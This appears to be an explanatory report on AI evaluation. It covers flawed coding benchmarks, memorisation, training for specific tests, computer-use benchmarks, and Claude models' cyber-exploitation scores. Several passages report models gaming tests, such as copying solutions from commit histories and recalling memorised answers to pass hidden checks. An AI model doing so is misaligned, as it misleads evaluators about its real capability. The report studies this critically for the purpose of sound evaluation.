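### Flaws in Verified and Pro

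The best score on Verified rose only six points in six months, to 80.9% by early 2026. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. In another 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the task description.

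One task is to make a program called pyreverse read Python's type hints. Its tests import `get_annotation`, a function the human programmer happened to write, so a correct solution with a different function name fails. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs. The task description mentions only one, but the tests cover all three.

OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks, about 16% of the 500. If all the unaudited tasks are sound, a model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best models were already scoring close to that, so small differences between their scores meant little.

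OpenAI also found that models had memorized some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a particular version of the software had introduced the parameter, and it guessed that hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

The company then used GPT-5 to prompt three models in different ways, over as many as 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each reproduced the details of a human fix. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them by accident, but OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. The results are good evidence that all three models had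 been exposed to some of the tasks, but they don't measure how many points that exposure added to any model's score.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best score on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents and a human researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so more may be broken.

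The best score is higher than these findings should allow. The engineers thought the main problem in about 69 tasks was that the tests were too easy, so an incomplete fix could pass. That leaves about 180 tasks that could reject a correct solution or mislead the model. A model that solved everything else would score about 75%, so one that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 36 of them. It may have guessed the hidden requirements, or remembered or found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

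OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which tests people use. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, checked the whole set and concluded that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, which is close to the engineers' 180 tasks in 731 (about 25%).

OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, because pull requests and their tests were never meant for that purpose. It did not recommend a replacement for Pro. Another approach is to keep adding new tasks, whose answers a model cannot remember. SWE-rebench does this with its monthly sets, as does SWE-bench-Live, which *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) lists among the newer tests.

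### Memory, practice and broader skill

A model's coding score can rise because it has memorized answers, because it was trained on the same kind of task, or because it has become better at programming in general. Evaluators need different evidence to identify each cause.

Evaluators can rule out memory by using tasks that were not in the training data. Golubev and colleagues' agent gained 20.5 points on the May tasks and 17.1 on the June tasks, compared with 27.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on having seen the tasks. Some of the progress on Verified may have been specific to that benchmark, especially since the team used 50 of its tasks to monitor training. But judging by the pass@10 scores, each monthly set has only about 40 tasks, which is too few to be confident about a gap of this size.

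Developers can also search their training tasks for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This check can find reused or reworded questions, but it does not cover pretraining data, and a training task that passes can still be very good practice for the test.

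The effect of practice is easier to see on tests of related skills. Zhu and colleagues compared models that other teams had fine-tuned on successful attempts at SWE-bench-style tasks. All started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which solved 7.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Training on R2E-Gym raised this to 34.4% but lowered the score on SWT-Bench, where the model has to write a test that exposes a bug, from 9.4% to 3.3%. A programmer who had become much better at fixing bugs would be unlikely to get worse at reproducing them.

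Narrow practice does not always have this effect. A model trained on another collection, SWE-smith, reached 40.2% on Verified and also improved at writing tests, to 13.8%. Zhu and colleagues' training mix, which included writing tests and building software from scratch, led to lower bug-fixing scores but the best result on SWT-Bench, at 18.1%. That result is also partly due to direct practice for SWT-Bench, and Zhu and colleagues were promoting the mix. All these models learned by imitation, and RL might have affected them differently.

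Wei and colleagues offer some evidence that RL on bug fixing can improve broader skills. Their model's score on CRUXEval, which asks what input a piece of code needs to produce a given output, rose from 60.5 to 71.6. Its maths score rose from 63.2 to 73.7, although this training included no maths. But the starting model scored 70.9 in maths when the grader also accepted answers in a different format, so most of that gain came from presenting answers as the test required. The model's general knowledge score barely changed. The gain on CRUXEval is better evidence of a by-product capability, though reading code is close to what the model had practised.

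### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use the term "training on the test task" for training that uses knowledge of what a test will involve. They do not regard this as malpractice, unlike training on the test's own questions, but it makes comparisons misleading because one model may have had much more of this training than another. Their remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same relevant data before testing.

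Newer models had seemed to score higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, for the same amount of training compute. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave old and new models equal practice, both followed the same relationship between compute and score, according to a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The researchers also report that apparent "emergence", where an ability seems to arrive suddenly once models are large enough, mostly vanished. Scores began to rise at much smaller model sizes, so some small models had probably scored poorly more because they lacked practice with the test than because they lacked the ability it was meant to measure.

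A later study, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), used RL to give models this practice at test time. Fine-tuned models outperformed their base models by about 27% on average, but this advantage almost disappeared once the base models had practised. Some models that had learned from a stronger teacher kept an advantage, which fits Yue and colleagues' view of distillation. These studies used exam questions and reasoning problems, which a model can answer in one response. Practice clearly matters in agentic coding too, but it may not explain the same share of the differences there.

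Giving models equal practice before comparing them is a good way to learn which developer builds models better, but it is less suitable for judging risk. Suppose that model A scores 60% on a dangerous task and model B scores 20%, and that both score 65% after the same practice. Model A is currently more dangerous, because anyone who obtains it gets a model that already scores 60%, whatever the reason for that score. An evaluator who reported only the scores after practice would hide this difference.

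The adjusted score does matter for model B. If the model's weights are public, or its developer plans more training, its 20% score may soon be out of date. How soon depends partly on the cost of practice. DeepSWE's gain of 19 points took about 9,200 chip-hours, which a small company could afford. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses practice in a related way, fine-tuning models that cannot yet do a task in order to predict when more capable models will manage it without fine-tuning. To assess risk, an evaluator therefore needs the score before practice to judge the present model, and the score after practice to judge what someone could soon make of it.

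Practice cannot fix a flawed test, because a model that remembers the answers will still remember them afterwards, and practice on tasks with overly strict tests may teach it to guess what such tests accept. Remembered answers make a model look more capable than it is, which may lead a developer to take unnecessary safety precautions. Tests that reject correct work make it look less capable, so the developer could wrongly conclude that it does not need stronger safeguards.

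## Computer use and office work in simulated software

Developers invested heavily in coding before they invested heavily in computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. This delay helps show how far skills transfer. If practice at coding were enough, models should have become good at office software before anyone built training environments for it.

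### How to build a simulated office

A training environment and a benchmark both need software, a task and a grader. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a paper from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators, explains how to build all three for 108 long computer tasks.

In one task, the model has to submit an expense claim. It reads the company's policy, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to bank charges and copies employee details from an old report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the model should claim. If the evidence conflicts, the model should ask the user. Another language model plays the user, using only the facts that the task's designers gave it.

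The team rebuilt 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, on its own servers. It filled them with records whose names, dates and amounts agree, and every attempt starts from the same records. The grader checks the results of the model's work, such as a submitted claim, against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. It ignores the order of the steps, so different methods can succeed. Ordinary code does most of the checking. A language model judges questions such as whether an email is appropriate, and these judgments account for 11.5% of the total score.

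Graders like this are easy to get wrong. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route will pass. To find such loopholes, the team had a coding agent write tests, two people complete each task, and several AI agents attempt it. Trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, because tasks proposed by a language model often had unrealistic files or loopholes. This skilled labour helps explain why good environments are expensive.

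### Why live websites do not work

The original OSWorld benchmark, from 2024, required models to use some real websites. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that some sites required proof that the visitor was human or blocked the visitor's internet address, and others changed their layout. Speedtest.net removed the export button that one task required, and tasks about future bookings stopped working as their dates passed. About ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 problems, some of which came from unclear instructions and faulty graders.

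That was for a benchmark that ran at most 50 attempts at once, while training might involve thousands. Even if the sites allowed all of them, successful attempts would create real bookings and visa applications that the developer could not undo before the next attempt. The developer also could not inspect the sites' internal records to check the result.

### From two-minute tasks to whole workflows

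A typical task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes, and people complete about 72% of the tasks. In July 2025, XLANG Lab reported 43.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 60.8% for the best agent system, which combined a model with other software. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% by June 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists August scores of 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 90.2% for the best agent system.

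OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. Its median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and tasks often involve several applications. The benchmark has two scores. Epoch AI explains that full completion is the percentage of tasks on which a model passes every checkpoint. Partial credit is the average share of checkpoints a model passes.

| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
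| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Benchmark's authors |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark's authors |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | Developer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Benchmark partner |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Benchmark partner |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Developer |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Developer, with modified tasks and grading |

The results for Sol and Opus 5 come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. It also lists a much higher result for Opus 5 at the same effort setting, 44.3% full completion and 77.7% partial credit, and Snorkel AI doesn't explain the difference. The leaderboard site Steel.dev, which collected the results for Muse Spark and Fable 5.1, warns that a new release of the benchmark in August changed both tasks and grading. Some developers report scores only on an "offline" subset. Scores have clearly risen since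 June, but small differences between models mean little.

Partial credit is a poor guide to how many tasks a model completes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both satisfied about 49% of checkpoints, but Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the highest score published by November 2026, 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That score is partial credit on the offline subset of a newer version, OSWorld 2.1. A model could get it by completing 89.3% of the tasks and failing the rest entirely, or by missing about a tenth of the checkpoints on every task and completing none.

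Whether a full-completion or partial-credit score is more useful depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An employer may have little use for an expense claim with the wrong total. But someone who wants a model's help with something harmful may be able to finish the last few steps alone, so an evaluator who looks only at full completion could underestimate the risk.

The number of steps allowed also affects scores. According to Snorkel AI, Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of the tasks and got 20.3% partial credit with 150 steps. With 500 steps, it completed 13.9% and got 49.1% partial credit. GPT-5.5 completed 13% under either limit. A 150-step limit would therefore have left a large elicitation gap for Opus 4.7 and almost none for GPT-5.5.

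### Whether the gains followed the investment

Computer-use scores rose quickly while developers were buying more training environments. Claude's score on the original OSWorld nearly doubled between July 2025 and June 2026. The environments included copies of websites bought by OpenAI. Chetan Rane estimated that reinforcement learning's share of Scale AI's training work more than doubled in the six months to February 2026.

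The timing fits, but models were also getting better at coding and reasoning, which could have helped with computer use. There was some sign of this before most of the investment, when XLANG Lab found that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model without specific training for computer use, scored up to 23.0%, compared with about 5% for the older GPT-4o. But UI-TARS, a model built for computer use, scored 40.0%, which the lab attributed mainly to extensive recordings of people using computers.

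Dedicated training did not keep specialised models ahead of general ones. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a family of models built for computer use. The largest, with more than a trillion parameters, did about as well on OSWorld 2.0 as Opus 4.8, a general model, and worse than Opus 5. Google used to offer a separate model for computer use but has since built the skill into Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

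Developers have also begun to train for office work more broadly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the model received "targeted training for professional environments". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the next version to follow the templates professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents.

OpenAI's own results for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, allow a rough comparison:

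| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (business tasks from start to finish) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline subset, partial credit | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work) | 22.4% | 64.6% |

Targeted training would explain Astra's large gain on business tasks, but its score for scientific work rose even more. Astra may be better at long tasks of many kinds, or OpenAI may have trained it for science too. Finding out would require testing a version of Astra without the office training.

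### Corecraft: training in one simulated company

In *EnterpriseGym CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) tested a model before and after training it in a single simulated company, an online shop for PC parts called Corecraft. The model works in customer support. It uses 23 software tools, rather than a screen, for actions such as searching orders and processing returns, and has more than 2,500 linked records of customers, products, warranties and other items.

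Tasks range from looking up an order to checking whether the parts of a computer are compatible, replacing any that aren't and calculating the new price. Some include problems common in real company data. For instance, a search returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate when there are more. When asked for all of November's orders for a product, GPT-5.2 received exactly ten, going back only to 18 November, and treated them as the full list.

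Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, and a language model judged whether the answer met them. During training, the reward was the fraction of criteria met, but in the final test an answer had to meet all of them to pass. Rewarding partial success helps on hard tasks. Suppose a task has ten criteria and four attempts meet 5, 6, 6 and 7 of them. An all-or-nothing reward would give every attempt zero, and the model would learn nothing. With rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, group relative policy optimization gives the best attempt an advantage of +1.41, the worst −1.41 and the other two zero.

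The team trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, using a version of this method. In a single pass through the training tasks, the model attempted each one 16 times, each time in a separate copy of the company. The researchers then tested it on Corecraft tasks kept out of training and on benchmarks from other groups.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out Corecraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
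| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL Parallel (several tool calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL Simple (single tool calls) | 91.5% | 93.5% |

On the held-out tasks, the trained model scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 (33.5%) and almost as high as GPT-5.1 (36.9%). The gain on τ²-Bench Retail is less surprising, because that benchmark also tests customer service for a shop. The gain on Toolathlon is better evidence of transfer, since its tasks include grading students' assignments and managing servers. Toolathlon's grader checks the results of the model's actions, so the model could not have raised that score merely by learning to get high marks from the language model that judged its training. Before this training, the model already made over 90% of BFCL's tool calls correctly, which suggests that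 little of the improvement came from learning the right format.

Much of the improvement on Toolathlon was in reliability. The number of tasks the model solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19 out of 108, while the number it solved at least once rose only from 32 to 38. The trained model also averaged 33 turns per task, up from 28, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more thorough exploration and checking.

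All the authors work at Surge AI, which sells training environments and benefits if customers believe that a realistic one teaches widely useful skills. The researchers trained only one model and did not compare Corecraft with a simpler or less realistic environment. The study provides some evidence that practice in one simulated company can help with other office tasks, but it doesn't establish that Corecraft's realism was the reason, and a cheaper environment might have worked as well.

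### Mixed evidence from other researchers

Mehta and colleagues cite *ToolRL* (Qian and colleagues, 2025), which found that models trained with reinforcement learning could handle unfamiliar uses of tools that models trained with supervised fine-tuning struggled with. This is evidence that training transfers between tools, but not that it transfers between very different kinds of work.

Independent evidence about frontier models is less direct, because outsiders don't know exactly what training those models received. *OSWorld 2.0* does show how the models approach unfamiliar office tasks. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on writing code, calling software interfaces and editing files directly. This worked well where an application had a structured interface, but less well where an important condition appeared only on the screen. Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between these methods and clicking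 through the software. These observations come from one run per model, so they may not be typical, but they suggest that coding practice helps most with the parts of office work that a model can turn into coding problems.

Developers also hope that practice will teach general habits such as recovering from mistakes. But the models in the OSWorld 2.0 study spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them. They often lost track of conditions, missed information that arrived during the task, or guessed when they should have asked. Newer models score higher and may have improved in these respects.

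Dwarkesh Patel has doubts about transfer partly because skills learned on short tasks might fail on long ones. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes and none longer than 163 minutes. Small errors accumulate over a long task, so success rates can fall with length even when every skill transfers perfectly. A model with an independent 80% chance of completing each two-minute piece of work would finish a 20-minute task about 11% of the time and a 1.6-hour task almost never. The models did better than this calculation predicts, so the decline is not good evidence against transfer.

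Models may also have trouble moving between operating systems. In *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks*, Ellis (2026) reports that agents were significantly less robust across platforms than people in a test covering Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web.

### Skills that nobody trains

People who expect broad transfer argue that it matters little if models need far more practice than people do. As Dwarkesh Patel presents their case, a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. On this view, how quickly a model learns from its input during a single session matters more, and reinforcement learning seems to be improving that. If new employees need six months to become useful, a model that could hold six months of experience in its input might learn the job without any change to its weights.

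If this view is right, untrained skills will improve along with trained ones, and the gap between them will narrow as training becomes more varied. In Dwarkesh Patel's extreme example, a model trained only in simulations could have judged better than Lyndon Johnson himself how to win his 1948 Senate race.

Patel thinks computer use may soon be solved, but he expects skills that nobody can simulate to keep lagging until models learn more efficiently. He adds that whatever a model learns in a session is lost unless the learning also changes its weights.

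Rane takes a position between these two, that skills generalise only to a limited extent. If he is right, untrained skills should improve when they resemble trained ones and otherwise change little. Different developers' models would then become more specialised, as Kantrowitz expects.

The evidence so far fits Rane's view best. Training in Corecraft helped most clearly with other tasks that involve finding records, applying rules and using tools in the right order. Cybersecurity may be another example of transfer between related skills. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports substantial gains there, although Anthropic avoided training the model on cyber tasks. But none of these results involves a skill as far from the training as running a business or an election campaign, the kind of skill the optimists and Patel disagree about most.

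These views also give an evaluator different reasons to repeat a test. If transfer is broad, any large training run could make a low score on a dangerous skill out of date, even if the developer didn't intend to improve that skill. If transfer is narrow, the score should stay low until someone builds an environment for that skill or a closely related one. It could then rise within a single round of training, as GLM 4.6's score did in Corecraft.

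## Cybersecurity skills in Anthropic's Claude models

At different times, Anthropic has trained its Claude models for cybersecurity, left the skill alone, tried to reduce it, and avoided training it. The company has also published cybersecurity test scores for most of these models, so readers can follow one capability through several training choices. But the models differ in many other ways, and only Anthropic knows exactly how it trained them, so this is not a controlled experiment.

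Most of the tests involve finding vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software, and exploiting them to make the software do something its owner does not allow. An attacker needs to do both, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains, but a defender can often fix a flaw without exploiting it.

### From defensive training to avoidance

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025) described the cyber skills of earlier Claude models as by-products of building generally useful assistants. The company no longer wanted to rely on them arising this way to help defenders. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small research team worked on improving the model's ability to find vulnerabilities in code, patch them, and test simulated security systems for weaknesses. The team deliberately avoided improvements that clearly favour attackers, such as advanced exploitation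 and writing malware.

Given ten attempts per problem, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of Cybench, a benchmark drawn from security competitions. Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had solved 35.9%. Sonnet 4.5 also did better with one attempt than Opus 4.1 did with ten. Opus 4.1 is only two months older and is more expensive. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software from a short description. Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of them with a spending limit of $2 per vulnerability, and 66.7% with 30 attempts, which cost about $45 per vulnerability.

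The targeted work probably contributed to these gains, since a cheaper model overtook the company's best one so quickly. But Anthropic gave no scores for a version of Sonnet 4.5 without that work, so the work's share of the improvement is unknown.

The training was also less purely defensive than the post's title suggests. Competition problems like Cybench's often require exploiting a flaw as well as finding it. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic as listing "basic penetration testing" among the skills it focused on, which can be used with or without the system owner's permission.

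In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It was so much better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that the company gave it only to selected partners, who used it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic attributed these skills to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. With Opus 4.7, it tried to "differentially reduce" cyber skills, that is, to lower them relative to the model's other abilities.

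Anthropic tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skills, but to measure the effect, it would have to compare the model with a version trained without those efforts. When Anthropic later released Sonnet 5, which it described only as "not a model optimized for cyber capabilities", it still described Opus 4.7 as the more capable of the two at cyber tasks.

Anthropic was firmer about its next two Opus models, saying it had "intentionally avoided" training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. A developer could honestly describe a model as "not optimized" for cybersecurity even if its broad training mix had included some cyber tasks. Taken literally, "intentionally avoided" rules out training on defensive tasks too, so within nine months Anthropic had gone from promoting such training in one model to avoiding it in others.

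Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the document published with the model's safety tests, says that any cyber skill the model has "likely" comes from general improvements. A developer knows which tasks it trained a model on but can't easily trace a skill to the training that produced it.

### Scores for finding and exploiting

Anthropic's most useful test for comparing how well a model finds flaws with how well it exploits them is OSS-Fuzz, which Anthropic built from a Google programme that automatically tests open-source software. The model gets about 830 starting points in 228 projects. At each one, it must find a flaw without hints and then develop an exploit as far as it can. It scores 0.2 for making the program crash and 1.0 for taking control of it, with three grades in between.

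Opus 5 found a flaw in 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 in 80.0%, but Opus 5 developed a full exploit for only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. The Mythos 5 figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers both that model and Fable 5, a publicly available version with the same weights and additional safeguards. The *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 adds results for that later model.

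| Model | Anthropic on cyber training | OSS-Fuzz: flaws found | OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | Firefox 147: full exploits | ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Avoided it | 61.5% or 38.5% | 0 | 8.8% | 2 |
| Mythos Preview | Credited general gains | 76.7% | 12 | 70.8% | Not given |
| Mythos 5 | No clear statement | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% | 132 |
| Opus 5 | Avoided it | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% | 99 |
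| Mythos 5.1 | No clear statement | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% | 222 |

Anthropic switched off its safeguards for these tests, so automatic blocking does not explain the differences.

The June card gives Opus 4.8's OSS-Fuzz figure as 61.5%, but the July card gives it as 38.5%. These add up to 100%, so the July figure may be the percentage of targets on which the model found nothing. The June figure is more likely to be right, since it appears in both the text and a chart caption. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 in finding flaws is 18 points using the June figure and 41 points using the July figure.

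The two models produced only 17 full exploits on OSS-Fuzz between them, split 4 to 13. Two equally able models would split 17 exploits at least that unevenly about 5% of the time, so this difference alone is fairly weak evidence that Mythos 5 is better at exploitation.

The Firefox test is stronger evidence. The model being tested receives crashes that an older model, Opus 4.6, found in Firefox 147, and has to turn one into a working exploit. Mozilla has since patched the flaws, and the test leaves out some of the browser's defences, so a success is not a working attack on an ordinary user. In 250 attempts, Opus 5 produced 131 full exploits and Mythos 5 produced 221.

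Both models usually made at least partial progress, Opus 5 in 218 attempts and Mythos 5 in 225. Opus 5 turned 60% of those attempts into full exploits, while Mythos 5 turned 98%. These results show that Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at the early stages of exploitation but much worse at finishing. Anthropic interprets the similar partial-progress counts as near-equality at finding vulnerabilities, but the test supplied the vulnerabilities, so neither model had to find any.

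The gap is smaller on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known vulnerabilities in a component of the Chrome browser and divides exploitation into 16 steps. Each model made five attempts per vulnerability with automatic reminders to keep trying if it stopped early, and five without. With reminders, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 steps and Mythos 5 averaged 10.80. Without them, Opus 5 averaged 9.62, so the reminders brought out some capability it did not otherwise show.

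Opus 5 did slightly better on ExploitBench than Mythos Preview, which averaged 9.90 steps, although Mythos Preview had only three attempts per vulnerability. On the other two tests, Opus 5 was clearly worse than Mythos Preview at producing full exploits.

A fourth test, ExploitGym, contains hundreds of known vulnerabilities and measures how many a model can exploit within a time limit. According to Anthropic, four research institutions developed it, with contributions from security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with six hours. An evaluator who stopped after two hours would have underestimated the difference. Each model judged whether its own exploits used the intended vulnerability, so a model that applied a looser standard could have received a higher score.

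### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyberattack usually takes more than one exploit. CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out an operation with many dependent stages. Irregular wrote the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private to avoid contamination. On nine of its challenges, Opus 5 succeeded 33.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% for Sonnet 5, 24.4% for Opus 4.8 and 47.0% for Mythos 5.

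The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a much smaller difference. It gave early versions of the models access to simulated networks and let them use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Simulated network | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" (a company network) | Completed 8 of 10 attempts | Completed 6 of 10 attempts | Matched Mythos 5 |
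| "Doing Life" (similar, with basic defences) | Reached step 22 of 23 | Reached step 21 | Reached step 21 |
| "Cooling Tower" (an industrial control system) | Not completed | Not completed | Completed 3 of 10 attempts |

Two extra successes in ten attempts could easily be due to chance. On "Doing Life", Opus 5 got furthest but completed fewer steps on average than either Mythos model. The institute concluded that all three were similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once they had access.

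This is surprising, because Opus 5 was far behind at developing exploits. One explanation is that the institute's networks contain common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, so attacking them may require little development of difficult new exploits. Success may depend more on planning, keeping track of findings and recovering from mistakes, which are general agentic skills that developers train for heavily.

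The networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show that the models could attack a well-protected company. But many small organisations have no one watching their networks either, so Opus 5's weakness in exploit development is little reassurance for them. The institute also expected the models to score higher with more tokens, so its results are lower bounds.

### Whether these are separate skills

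The OSS-Fuzz results tentatively suggest that finding flaws and exploiting them are not one skill, so a score for one may not predict the other. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 found flaws equally often, but Mythos 5 produced over three times as many full exploits.

The score for finding flaws may have reached a ceiling. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all scored between 78.7% and 80.0%, although their exploitation scores were far apart. If the remaining fifth of the targets are nearly impossible under the test's conditions, a model could be much better at finding flaws without scoring higher. Checking this would require other tests, but in June 2026 Epoch AI found no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that still had room for improvement, except perhaps OSS-Fuzz itself.

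Exploiting could also be a harder test of the same skill as finding. Two students may both get full marks on an easy algebra exam and very different marks on a hard one. A model that exploits better than another but finds less would be clearer evidence of two separate skills. Mythos 5.1 comes closest, with more full exploits than Mythos 5 and a lower finding score, but the finding scores differ by only about 11 targets in 830, which could be chance.

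External evidence suggests that the two skills at least improved at different times. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most measuring exploitation, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Earlier models had rarely managed to develop full exploits.

Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws is less certain. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more vulnerabilities mainly because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead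 maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

The skills also complement each other, because a model that can build an exploit can use it to check that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why some of the model's users reported few false alarms. Having few false alarms can save a security team a lot of work, but a count of flaws found does not reflect that benefit.

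Evaluators should therefore score finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them separately, even if the two skills share an underlying ability. Opus 5 scored high at finding flaws but could not exploit them as well as Mythos 5 could, and a test of exploitation alone would have missed how useful Opus 5 was to defenders. Anthropic's safeguards make a similar distinction, letting any user search source code for vulnerabilities with Opus 5 but blocking requests to write exploits.

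### Where Mythos's skills came from

Anthropic has not clearly said that it trained Mythos 5 on cyber tasks, so the model's advantage over Opus 5 in exploitation may not come from such training. The Mythos 5 card describes training only in general terms, and the introduction to its cyber results doesn't mention whether cyber tasks were included. Neither does the introduction to the cyber results for Mythos 5.1. The equivalent passage in the Opus 5 card begins by stating that Anthropic did not deliberately train that model on cyber tasks.

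That contrast is weak evidence, because Anthropic may mention the absence of cyber training only for models it wants to present as less dangerous.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks Mythos Preview was probably trained on cyber tasks, whereas Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skills to general gains. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute also increasingly sees cyberattack skills as a by-product of improvements in autonomy and programming. The institute came to this view after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview in its tests. General gains could explain similar progress at two companies, but so could both companies training for the same valuable skill.

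Epoch AI's review establishes that the improvement in exploitation was real but doesn't identify the cause. It reports that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skills, while the version released in April was much stronger. Something Anthropic did between the two versions therefore made a large difference. It could have been practice on cyber tasks, or more reinforcement learning on code and long agentic tasks.

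The comparison with Opus 5 gives evidence for both sides. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which suggests it is smaller, although Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes. Yet Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are about equally strong in general. They scored 160.73 and 159.46 on an index that combines many of Anthropic's benchmarks, a difference well within the margin of error. If general ability alone determined skill at exploitation, Opus 5 should have done about as well as Mythos 5 on the Firefox test. It did much worse, which fits Millidge's view.

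Model size could still explain part of the gap. A larger model may store more information about how particular programs work, which might help more with writing exploits than with the average benchmark. The index also depends on which benchmarks Anthropic includes and how heavily it trained each model for them.
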